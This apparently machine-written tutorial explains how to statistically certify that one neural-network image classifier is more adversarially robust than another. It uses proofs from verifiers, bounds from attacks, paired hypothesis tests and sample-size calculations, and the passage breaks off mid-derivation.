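# Statistical methods for certifying that one neural network is more robust than another

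## What it means for one network to be more robust than another

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "stop" or "yield" for a photograph of a road sign. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on labelled examples. A change to an image that is too slight for a person to notice can make these networks misclassify an image they had classified correctly. Adversarial robustness is a network's resistance to such changes. An engineer choosing between two trained networks for a car or a medical scanner will want to know which is more robust.

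Only a proof can show that no small change to a given image fools a network, but proofs are slow and sometimes can't be completed. Nobody can run a proof on every image the network will process, so engineers test a sample, and the results vary from sample to sample. Statistical certification combines proof and sampling. It produces a statement of the form "network A is more robust than network B", with a limit on how often the procedure would produce such a statement by mistake.

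### Local robustness and the critical radius

An image x is a grid of pixel values between 0 and 1. A network f gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. A perturbation is a change to x. Its size is commonly measured by the L∞ ("L-infinity") norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. A perturbation of size up to ε can therefore change every pixel at once, making each one brighter or darker by at most ε. An adversarial example is an image x′ within ε of x that the network misclassifies.

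Let y be the true class of x. The network is *locally robust* at x if

f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Local robustness is hard to check because it must hold for every neighbour of an input. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, point out that a single image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, can have over 10^200 neighbours. That is too many to test one at a time, so a program called a verifier tries to prove local robustness at an input without listing the neighbours.

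The *critical radius* at x is the largest perturbation size at which the network is still locally robust there. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, find it by searching over values of ε. In their worked example, the true critical radius is 0.0035. The verifier proves the network safe at 0.003 and finds an adversarial example at 0.005, so the search places the radius between those values and records the lower one. They argue for measuring the radius, and not just checking robustness at one ε, because two networks may be robust on the same share of inputs at that ε, one barely and the other by a wide margin.

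### Whether a wrong answer can be robust

The definition also covers the unperturbed image, since x is at distance zero from itself. An input that the network misclassifies therefore counts as non-robust at every ε and has no critical radius.

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts definitions of robustness by what they compare the network's prediction at x′ with: its own prediction at x ("prediction change"), the true class of x ("corrupted instance", the version above) or the true class of x′ ("error region"). The three agree when the network classifies x correctly and the perturbation is too small to change what the image shows, which is a reason to keep ε small. If ε is large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, the corrupted-instance definition counts a network as failing when it correctly classifies the new image as an 8.

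Recent work is split on how to define robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, and Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness*, define it by prediction change. Mu and Lim and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) use the true class.

If networks are ranked by prediction change, one that always makes the same wrong prediction counts as robust, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) noted in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. No classifier could score better than a program that answered "7" to every image. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, defended prediction change, at least for training. They objected that scoring against the true class penalizes inaccuracy as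 if it were a lack of robustness, when the training objective already has a separate term for accuracy. That seems fair for training, but it matters less to someone choosing a network to use, because a consistently wrong answer doesn't help them. Scoring against the true class does mean that part of a gap between A and B may be ordinary accuracy, so a report of the comparison should also give both networks' accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

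How robust a network appears can depend heavily on the definition used. One of the networks that Casadio and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, kept its output scores within a fixed distance on 100% of test images, but kept the correct class's score highest on only 34%.

Another option is to drop misclassified inputs, as Bosman and colleagues do. This suits their purpose of describing each network's critical radii, but they acknowledge that the set of images may then differ between networks. In a comparison, that difference can reverse the ranking. Suppose that A classifies 99 of 100 images correctly and is robust on 70 of them, while B classifies 76 correctly and is robust on 60. Among correctly classified images, B scores 79% and A scores 71%, even though B is robust on ten fewer images.

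### Two senses of "global"

Local robustness concerns one input, and as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) remarks, designers are typically not interested in just one. *Global robustness* here means a probability. Draw an input X at random from a stated distribution, say the handwritten digits that a postal scanner will meet. Then

R(f) = P(f is locally robust at X),

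which is the same as the probability that the critical radius at X is at least ε. Mangal (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argued for a requirement of this kind on the ground that real inputs come from distributions that no adversary controls, and that robustness everywhere is more than a practical network can deliver. (The name there was "probabilistic robustness", a term that other authors, such as Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, keep for robustness to random perturbations instead of the worst one.)

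Much of the verification literature instead uses "global" for a property that must hold at every point of the input space. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), for example, defines its problem over a whole rectangular box of inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen observe that no classifier that predicts at least two classes can be robust at every point, because some inputs lie right beside the boundary between classes. Blohm, Indri and colleagues likewise observe in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025) that a classifier can satisfy the property only by predicting the same class everywhere. The usual solution is to require robustness only where the network is confident. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen measure confidence as the difference between the highest and second-highest class scores, and look for the smallest difference above which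 no perturbation changes the predicted class.

Their approach can catch rare failures that a sample tends to miss, since robustness at a thousand tested inputs does not imply robustness at the next one. In their experiments, the program VHAGaR showed that networks were vulnerable at confidence levels averaging 9.2 times those revealed by sampling from a dataset. They concede, however, that the every-point property also covers images of pure noise that no camera would produce. A verifier cannot exclude these images because nobody has a formal description of the meaningful ones.

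Confidence thresholds also can't be compared directly between networks, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten raises its threshold tenfold without changing its answers or its robustness at any input. A threshold of 3 for A and 5 for B therefore does not show which is more robust. R(A) and R(B) are on the same scale, but unlike the thresholds, they depend on the input distribution. A might be more robust than B on handwritten digits and less robust on printed ones.

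### The running example

Suppose that, at some fixed ε, network A is robust on 62% of the whole input distribution and network B on 55%. These two sets of inputs overlap as follows.

| | B robust | B not robust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robust | 51% | 11% | 62% |
| A not robust | 4% | 34% | 38% |
| Total | 55% | 45% | 100% |

Each network scores 1 on an input where it is robust and 0 where it is not. The *paired difference* on an input is A's score minus B's. It is +1 on the 11% of inputs where only A is robust, −1 on the 4% where only B is, and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.11 − 0.04 = 0.07, which equals R(A) − R(B). The *discordance rate*, the probability that exactly one of the networks is robust, is 15%.

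Both figures are plausible. Le and Cao surveyed eleven papers on improving certified robustness, and the largest improvement in each paper ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 percentage points. None of the eleven reported a confidence interval. If A's robustness at an input were unrelated to B's, the discordance rate would be about 49%. It is likely to be lower, because Bosman and colleagues found that an image with a large critical radius for one network generally has a large one for others too, though this pattern was weaker on test images than on training images.

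### The claim as a hypothesis test

The engineer does not know the table. The claim to certify is R(A) > R(B), and the *null hypothesis* is its denial, R(A) ≤ R(B). A test uses the results on sampled inputs to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. Its *error level*, often 5%, is an upper bound on the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, that is, of certifying A when A is no more robust than B. The error level is a property of the procedure, not the probability that a particular certificate is wrong, which also depends on how often people test networks that are no more robust than the ones they are compared with.

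*Power* is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when A is better by a given amount. A test with 90% power against a gap of 7 points may have hardly any against a gap of 1, so a failure to reject is not evidence that the networks are equal. The sample may have been too small to detect a difference, a point that *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes about leaderboards of language models.

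If 100 inputs, the number that Le and Cao used for each network, fell exactly as in the table, only A would be robust on 11 and only B on 4. *StrictPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark from another area of AI evaluation, describes the standard exact test for such data. The test ignores the 85 inputs on which the networks agree. If the networks were equally robust, each of the other 15 would be a fair coin toss between A and B, and the probability of 11 or more for A would be 5.9%. That is above 5%, so the test does not certify A, even though A is more robust.

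A *confidence interval* gives a range for the gap rather than a yes-or-no answer. A 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true gap in 95% of repeated samples. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives the usual approximate interval for paired data as the average paired difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of their number. Here that is 7 points plus or minus about 7.5, or roughly −0.5 to 14.5, which barely includes zero.

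All of this arithmetic assumes *independent sampling*, meaning that every input comes from the same distribution and no draw influences another. Both networks are tested on the same inputs, so the differences are paired, but the inputs must still be independent of one another. Ten nearly identical frames from one video, for example, carry little more information than one frame.

### The test set and the population behind it

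"A is more robust than B on MNIST" can be a claim about the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set or about handwritten digits in general. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name a similar pair of quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST. According to a summary by the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, "benchmark accuracy" is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" estimates performance across a broader population of similar questions.

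If the engineer has a definite result for all 10,000 test images on both networks, the gap on the test set can be found by counting. *Resolution Diagnostics* states that for a claim about exactly those items, "no hypothesis test is needed". Huang (2026), in *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size*, says that when the entries and their outcomes are fixed, their average is an exact summary, and any interval has to come from some other declared source of randomness.

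Verification is usually too slow to run on all 10,000 MNIST test images, so people test a random sample of them. The results support a claim about those 10,000 images. A claim about handwritten digits in general also requires treating the test set as a sample from some larger population. Mu and Lim suggest in a footnote that, for MNIST to be an unbiased sample, that population would have to be the handwriting of American employees and high school students.

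Common practice is looser than either. Le and Cao verified the first 100 images in the file, as did Bosman and colleagues. Those images work as a random sample only if the order of the file is unrelated to how hard the images are. An engineer who wants a stated error rate can avoid this assumption by drawing the images at random.

### Doubts that more inputs do not remove

Error levels and intervals account for the uncertainty that comes from testing only a sample of inputs, and testing more inputs reduces it. A claim that one training method produces more robust networks than another also has to account for variation between training runs, because the same method can give very different results from one run to the next. Among ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed, Le and Cao found a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points in the share of inputs proved robust. This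 variation does not affect a claim about two particular networks that are already trained.

The remaining source of doubt exists even when both networks are fixed. Some inputs are *undecided*, meaning that the verifier finds no proof of robustness and the attack, a search for an adversarial example, finds no error. Bosman and colleagues gave each verification query up to an hour on small MNIST networks, but about 9% of the 107,495 queries ran out of time or memory. They got around most of these failures by searching at other values of ε, which is not possible when comparing networks at one fixed ε.

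In the running example, suppose the verifier can prove A robust on only 58% of inputs, and the attack on B finds no error on 59%, counting only inputs that B classifies correctly. The true values are still 62% and 55%, but the results are equally consistent with R(A) = 58% and R(B) = 59%. Testing a million inputs would not change this, so only a better verifier or a better attack can establish which network is more robust.

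## Lower and upper bounds from proofs and attacks

Even when some inputs are undecided, the decided ones limit how robust each network can be. Every proof raises the lowest score a network could have, and every adversarial example reduces the highest. The engineer can certify that A is more robust than B when A's lowest possible score exceeds B's highest.

### Three outcomes for each input

The engineer first runs the network on the unperturbed image. If the network misclassifies it, the network is non-robust there. Otherwise, an attack searches for an adversarial example within ε. If it finds one, the network is non-robust, which anyone can confirm by running the network on the perturbed image. If it finds none, a verifier tries to prove that none exists. Each input ends up proved robust, shown non-robust or undecided.

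*Certified accuracy* is the share of inputs proved robust. *Accuracy under attack* is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which the search found no adversarial example. An input with a valid proof is robust, and a robust input survives every attack, so

certified accuracy ≤ share of inputs that are robust ≤ accuracy under attack.

The gap between the lower and upper bounds is the share of inputs neither proved robust nor successfully attacked. These bounds hold exactly for the inputs tested, but extending them to the whole input distribution adds sampling error.

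Many papers report certified accuracy simply as "robust accuracy", but Maleki and Adibi (2026) point out in *Cascading Robustness Verification* that this figure depends on the verifier as well as the network. A robust input counts against the network if a weak verifier fails to prove it robust.

### How an attack searches

Most attacks use the slope of the network's scores. The standard one, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point within ε of the image. For each pixel, it computes whether brightening or darkening it would bring a wrong class's score closer to the correct one's. It moves every pixel a small step in that direction, pulls back any pixel that is more than ε from its original value, and repeats. After a set number of steps, it starts again from another random point.

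Attackers can make this search quite thorough. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose designers ran 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. But PGD can still get stuck where no small step helps, so its failure to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that the neighbourhood contains none.

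### How a verifier proves robustness

A verifier works with ranges of values instead of individual images. Suppose that the perturbation is a single number x between −1 and 1, and that the network computes two intermediate values from it:

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x).

The function max(0, ·), known as a ReLU, is the usual source of nonlinearity in these networks. Suppose also that the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, equals 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. The network is robust if the margin is positive for every allowed x.

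Interval bound propagation (IBP), the method that needs the least computation, tracks the range of each value separately. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is negative, so the proof fails. The network is still robust, because h₁ and h₂ can't both be 1 at the same x. IBP misses this because the separate ranges don't record how h₁ and h₂ depend on each other.

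A method called CROWN keeps more of it by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most 0.5x + 0.5, and h₂ is at most −0.5x + 0.5. Adding these bounds cancels x, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 1. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, which proves robustness. A refinement, α-CROWN, also adjusts the lines' slopes to get the best bound.

Real networks have thousands of ReLUs in successive layers, and any slack in one layer's bounds carries over to the next. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* notes that failures generally become more common with deeper networks or larger ε. Verifiers that stop at this stage are *incomplete*. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that they never verify a false property, but they return "unknown" if their bounds are too loose.

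A *complete* verifier continues by splitting the problem into cases, a procedure called branch-and-bound. In the example, it would consider x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately. If x ≥ 0, then h₂ is 0, and even plain intervals give a margin of at least 0.5. The same bound holds if x ≤ 0, because h₁ is then 0. If a case remains inconclusive, the verifier splits it again, until it has proved every case or found an adversarial example.

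With unlimited time, this always gives an answer for ReLU networks, but each split can double the number of cases. Only ReLUs whose input can be either positive or negative need splitting, but forty of them can produce about a trillion cases. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, can process tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026). This helps with ordinary inputs but does little against repeated doubling. Verifying local robustness is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every input. Engineers set a time limit, and an input that reaches it stays undecided.

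### When the bounds separate two networks

A is more robust than B on the tested inputs if

certified accuracy of A > accuracy under attack of B.

The amount by which it exceeds B's figure is the certifiable gap, the smallest difference in robustness that is consistent with the results.

In the running example, A is robust on 62% of inputs and B on 55%. Suppose 3% of inputs are undecided for each network. The certifiable gap then depends on whether each network is robust on its undecided inputs, which the engineer doesn't know.

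| A's undecided inputs are really | B's undecided inputs are really | Bounds for A | Bounds for B | Certifiable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robust | non-robust | 59–62% | 55–58% | 1 point |
| robust | robust | 59–62% | 52–55% | 4 points |
| non-robust | non-robust | 62–65% | 55–58% | 4 points |
| non-robust | robust | 62–65% | 52–55% | 7 points |

The certifiable gap between networks A and B is the true gap minus the share of inputs where A is robust but the verifier could not prove it, and minus the share where B is non-robust but the attack missed it. If the true gap is 7 points and 3% of inputs are undecided for each network, the certifiable gap is 1 point in the worst case. With 4% undecided for each, it is −1 in the worst case, and the bounds cannot show that A is more robust.

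To certify that A is more robust than B, the engineer needs a strong verifier for A and a strong attack on B. Proving that B is robust at some inputs, or finding an adversarial example for A, does not widen the certifiable gap. An engineer who has chosen in advance to test this claim can therefore spend the computing time on verifying A and attacking B.

The worst case seems pessimistic because it requires the attack on B to miss many adversarial examples, and on ordinary image benchmarks attacks seem to miss few. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports that on four benchmarks, PGD settled every solved non-robust case before branch-and-bound began. The VNN-COMP results are similar. SuperSimple, an entrant that uses only PGD and bound propagation, found adversarial examples in 33 of 200 queries on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, as many as the competition's winner,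 α,β-CROWN. If undecided inputs are mostly robust, the certifiable gap in the running example is about 4 points.

That is a reasonable guess, but it can't go into a certificate, because these counts include only adversarial examples that some program found, and PGD does badly on some networks. SoundnessBench, another VNN-COMP benchmark, contains adversarial examples deliberately hidden from PGD. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found them in 45 of 60 queries.

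### The undecided share in practice

Benchmark designers often filter out easy inputs, so the solved shares in VNN-COMP are a poor guide to what an engineer should expect. Ladner and colleagues also report results on unfiltered inputs for six image classifiers built by *certified training*, which makes a network's robustness easier to prove. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. In the table below, the upper bound is the certified accuracy plus the undecided share.

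| Images and ε | Network | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

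The bounds do not separate the networks in any of the three pairs. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points higher, but the verifier left more than twice as many inputs undecided for the wide network. If nearly all the undecided inputs are robust, the wide network is more robust by about 2 points. Many papers would still present the standard network's lead in certified accuracy as a clear win.

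Across all six networks, the 2,994 queries that timed out used about 830 hours of computing between them and contributed nothing to either bound.

Smaller problems leave fewer inputs undecided. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses robustness checks to study the internal parts of networks, reports timeout rates of 1% to 5% in its main experiments with a time limit of only 45 seconds. It excludes these timeouts from its robustness statistics. Doing the same when comparing two networks would mean assuming that undecided inputs resemble decided ones, even though they are undecided because they are hard. It is safer to count them against the network the engineer hopes to certify.

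### Making verification cheaper

Many inputs are easy to prove robust, so starting with a slow method wastes time. *Cascading* runs the fastest verifier first and passes on only the inputs it fails to prove. One valid proof from any verifier is enough, so a cascade proves at least as many inputs as its best member, provided each member runs to the same limits as it would alone. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses IBP, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and finally branch-and-bound for up to 400 seconds.

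Maleki and Adibi tested a two-stage cascade on MNIST. The slower verifier alone proved 22% of inputs robust in 156 minutes. Running a faster verifier first raised this to 36% and cut the time to 72 minutes. The slower verifier had often failed to converge, including on inputs that the faster one could prove robust. Attacks put the upper bound at 48%, so 12% of inputs were still undecided, which is more than enough to hide a gap of 7 points.

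Another approach is to prove several inputs robust together. BaVerLy, the program in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, groups images that activate the network in similar ways. It analyses each image separately through the early layers and then the group jointly. If the joint proof fails, BaVerLy identifies one suspect image, analyses it separately and continues with the rest. This reduced the average time for a set of inputs from 13 hours to 5. BaVerLy is a complete verifier, and the paper argues that completeness matters for comparisons in particular, because an incomplete verifier can lead a designer to the wrong conclusion about which network is more robust.

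Shorter time limits save even more computation. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared training methods by the best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy that each could reach. On CIFAR-10, cutting the limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 left those combinations unchanged and reduced total verification time for one method at ε = 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208. This suggests that the last 900 seconds rarely change a ranking by certified accuracy, though that ranking may not match true robustness.

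### Why one bound is not enough

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack each always produce a ranking, but the two rankings can disagree completely. Kaulen and colleagues retrained several published networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and measured both accuracies. One network was trained with IBP, which optimizes the network to do well on interval bounds. Another was trained with MTL-IBP, which mixes interval bounds with attacks during training.

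| Training method | Proved robust by bound propagation | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| MTL-IBP | 50.09% | 68.76% |

The IBP network's lower bound, from proofs, is 3 points higher than the MTL-IBP network's, but its upper bound, from attacks, is 11 points lower. Bound propagation works better on a network trained for it, so the IBP network's two bounds are only about 4 points apart, while the MTL-IBP network's are almost 19 points apart.

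Branch-and-bound largely settles the question. MTL-IBP's developers reported 51.35% for their original network with bound propagation and 63.24% with complete verification. The higher figure exceeds the retrained IBP network's maximum possible score. This is not a certificate, because the two figures compared come from separately trained copies, but it suggests that the ranking by attack is right in this case.

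Certified accuracy from bound propagation can rank networks unreliably, even when they were all trained by the same method. Kaulen and colleagues calculated the correlation between this ranking and the one from complete verification, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 1 among thirteen IBP networks at ε = 8/255, but 0.33 among ten MTL-IBP networks at ε = 2/255.

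Attacks also work better on some networks than on others. Mu and Lim warn that accuracy under attack depends on the attack, which may be tied to the model. They give the example of adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on examples produced by an attack. The network may then resist that attack better than it resists other attacks, so using the same attack to compare it with a network trained without it would overstate the first network's robustness.

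Architecture can have a similar effect. In VNN-COMP's traffic-sign benchmark, the networks replace many internal values with +1 or −1. The scores then change in jumps, with flat stretches between them, so an attack has no useful slope to follow. In 45 queries, α,β-CROWN found 36 adversarial examples, the runner-up Vibecheck found 22, and PyRAT, which came third overall, found one. PyRAT's search alone would therefore give an upper bound of 98%, when the true figure is at most 20%.

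Mu and Lim argue that even using both bounds offers limited insight into true robustness, because a substantial gap often remains between them and few models improve on both. They propose a measure based on random perturbations. Their objection is strong for large networks trained without verification in mind, but weaker for the CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 above, whose bounds are only 1.3 points apart. Bounds that are too wide also have an advantage over a misleading ranking, because the engineer can see that they are too wide.

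### Bounds that tighten as computation continues

Certified accuracy, the lower bound, can only rise as the verifier runs longer, and accuracy under attack, the upper bound, can only fall as the attack tries more starting points. Both bounds are valid throughout, so the engineer can check them every hour and stop as soon as A's lower bound exceeds B's upper bound.

Repeated checking of this kind does not increase the risk of a false certificate. If every undecided input counts against A, further computing on the same inputs can only move the results in A's favour or leave them unchanged. A test such as the coin-toss test that certifies A from partial results would therefore also certify it from complete ones. Adding new inputs until the results look good does increase that risk, and needs a statistical correction.

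*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees for the Hamming Distance* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) measures the Hamming distance between two images, which is the number of pixels in which they differ. An image's critical radius is the largest number of pixels that an attacker can change, by any amount, without causing an error. The paper's algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on the average critical radius over a test set. It processes many images in parallel, and its bounds tighten as it runs and can converge to the true value.

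However, the computation needed for the lower bound grows quickly with the number of pixels changed. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so showing that no change to two of them causes an error means ruling out 306,936 pairs. For three pixels, there are about 80 million combinations.

### Wrong verdicts

Everything above assumes that the verifier's proofs are correct. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but networks run on floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. A standard 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. Subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Two programs that add the same terms in a different order can therefore compute slightly different scores for the same network, and they may predict different classes if the top two are almost tied. A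 verifier could correctly prove that the exact network has a tiny positive margin even though the network makes an error when it runs.

The organizers of VNN-COMP had to change their rules because of this. Earlier editions allowed adversarial examples to violate the stated limits slightly. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one program could prove the original property while another refuted the slightly relaxed one. In 2026 the organizers required each adversarial example to lie exactly within the allowed perturbations, and ran it through one fixed version of the network software. An example that missed the output condition by no more than 0.0001 still earned points, but it could not overturn another program's proof. The organizers acknowledge that borderline cases may still get different results on other software.

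Ordinary programming errors matter too. In the main track, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid adversarial example, though the totals do not separate rounding errors from bugs. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer and 3,164 correct ones, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 and 2,637. Agate gave 955 such answers, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it handled adversarial examples. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, gave none.

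They also understate the problem, because false proofs are hard to catch. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network, but a false proof can be caught only if someone finds an adversarial example that contradicts it. On a benchmark of 200 queries about vision transformers, a newer type of image network, α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported all 200 as proved. The benchmark's designers had removed inputs with known adversarial examples, and no competitor found a new one, so all of ACT's answers counted as correct. ACT may have an unusually good method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be wrong, and the competition's rules provide no way to tell which.

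In a comparison, the upper bound for B is therefore easy to audit, but the lower bound for A is not. If the certifiable gap is 1 percentage point, false proofs on 1% of A's inputs can erase it, and the statistical error level does not account for them. The engineer can reduce this risk by attacking inputs marked as proved, or by using a verifier that accounts for rounding, as PyRAT's developers say theirs does on ordinary processors. It would be better if verifiers produced proofs that a separate, simpler program could check. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring this as a longer-term goal.

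### Verifying every input at once

A verifier that covered the whole input space would not need sampling, but it would have to treat both the image and the perturbation as unknown. VHAGaR, a program by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen for finding confidence thresholds, does this with a twin-network encoding, which puts two copies of the network into one optimization problem. One copy receives an arbitrary image and the other receives a perturbed version of it. The solver looks for the pair on which the first copy is most confident while the second predicts a different class. Extra constraints can link each neuron to its twin, so that the solver can use the fact that both copies perform nearly the same computation.

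Even with such constraints, the problem is much larger than verifying one image. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, which Drachsler-Cohen also co-wrote, acknowledges that existing verifiers of this kind can't handle networks as large as local verifiers can.

VNN-COMP gives some idea of the difference in scale. One of its benchmarks tests whether a controller's safety property holds at every point of a bounded state space. It requires only one copy of each network, and the networks have roughly 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Three programs solved all 12 queries. In a benchmark of perturbations around individual photographs, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries for a network with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, although some queries allowed only a single pixel to change.

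## How many inputs a comparison of fixed size needs

The number of inputs an engineer needs to test depends mostly on the size of the gap between the networks and how often they disagree. The calculations below apply when the engineer picks this number before seeing any results. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, call such methods "fixed-sample", and the methods' error guarantees fail if the engineer keeps checking the results and stops when they look good.

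### Estimating one network's robustness

Suppose the engineer tests n independent inputs and finds that the network is robust on a share R̂ of them. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this share will differ from the true R(f) by η or more:

P(|R̂ − R(f)| ≥ η) ≤ 2e^(−2nη²).

The proof uses Markov's inequality, which says that a nonnegative quantity with average m is at least c with probability at most m/c. It applies this to e^(tS), where S is the sum of the n errors and t > 0. Because the inputs are independent, the average of e^(tS) is a product of n factors, one per input, and each factor is at most e^(t²/8) when scores are between 0 and 1. The probability of an overestimate of η or more is therefore at most e^(−tnη + nt²/8). This bound is smallest at t = 4η, where it equals e^(−2nη²). The same bound holds for underestimates, and adding the two gives the factor of 2 in front.

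Setting the right-hand side equal to the acceptable error probability δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2η²).

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), an estimate within 5 percentage points needs 738 inputs, and one within 1 point needs 18,445. Halving the margin of error quadruples the sample. The formula does not depend on the network or the number of pixels, so 738 inputs are enough for both a digit classifier and a network with a billion parameters, although verifying them may take far longer on the larger network.

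Hoeffding's inequality holds for every n and every R(f), but it requires more inputs than necessary. The usual normal approximation needs at most 9,604 inputs for a margin of 1 percentage point. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) uses similar reasoning to conclude that 10,000 samples are enough for that precision. Its samples come from a generative model, a program that turns random numbers into new images. Such a model can supply any number of independent inputs, but the estimate applies to the generated images, which may differ from the ones a camera will take.

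A loose inequality can greatly overstate how many inputs a comparison needs. *GREAT Score* (2023) also draws images from a generative model, but it averages a numerical robustness score instead of counting robust inputs. Its guarantee requires n ≥ 32e·ln(2/δ)/η², or about 128,000 images for a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence. For scores between 0 and 1, that is 174 times as many as Hoeffding's inequality requires. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of any bounded score, so the looseness of the proof accounts for most of those images.

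### The exact binomial interval

Each input is either robust or not, so the number of robust inputs in a sample follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The Clopper–Pearson interval is calculated directly from this distribution. If k of n inputs are robust, the lower end of a 95% interval is the value of R(f) at which k or more robust inputs would occur with probability 2.5%. The upper end is the value at which k or fewer would occur with probability 2.5%.

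For 62 robust inputs out of 100, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 52% to 72%, and Hoeffding's inequality gives 48% to 76%. The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time at every sample size, with no approximation. It does so slightly more often than 95% because the number of robust inputs has to be a whole number, so the tail probabilities can't equal 2.5% exactly.

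The exact binomial limit improves most on Hoeffding's when the proportion of robust inputs is near 0% or 100%. If all 100 sampled inputs are robust, the exact one-sided 95% lower limit R solves R^100 = 0.05, which gives 97.0%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 87.8%. Hoeffding's inequality allows for as much variation as scores between 0 and 1 can have, but the scores of a network that is nearly always robust vary very little.

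### Testing both networks on the same inputs

An engineer comparing A and B could draw a separate sample for each. A score that is 1 with probability R and 0 otherwise has variance R(1 − R). In the running example, that is 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356 for A and 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 for B. With n inputs per network, the estimated gap has variance (0.2356 + 0.2475)/n = 0.4831/n.

Now suppose that both networks see the same inputs. Write D for the paired difference on an input, Δ for its average (the gap) and ρ for the discordance rate. D² is 1 when exactly one network is robust and 0 otherwise, so its average is ρ. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives

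Var(D) = ρ − Δ².

Here the variance with shared images is 0.15 − 0.07² = 0.1451, less than a third of the 0.4831 with separate samples. The difference comes from inputs that are easy for both networks or hard for both. With separate samples, A might get easier images than B by chance, which adds noise to the estimated gap. Testing both networks on the same images removes this source of noise.

If A's robustness at an input were unrelated to B's, the paired variance would be 0.4831, the same as with separate samples. Pairing increases the variance only if one network tends to be robust where the other is not. That seems unlikely for two networks trained on the same task, since Bosman and colleagues found that critical radii agree closely across networks.

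To turn the variance into a sample size, let σ² be the variance of D. The average of n paired differences has a standard deviation of σ/√n and is approximately normal. A one-sided test at the 5% level certifies A if this average exceeds 1.645 σ/√n. To pass 80% of the time, the true gap must be above that threshold by another 0.842 σ/√n. The required number of inputs is therefore

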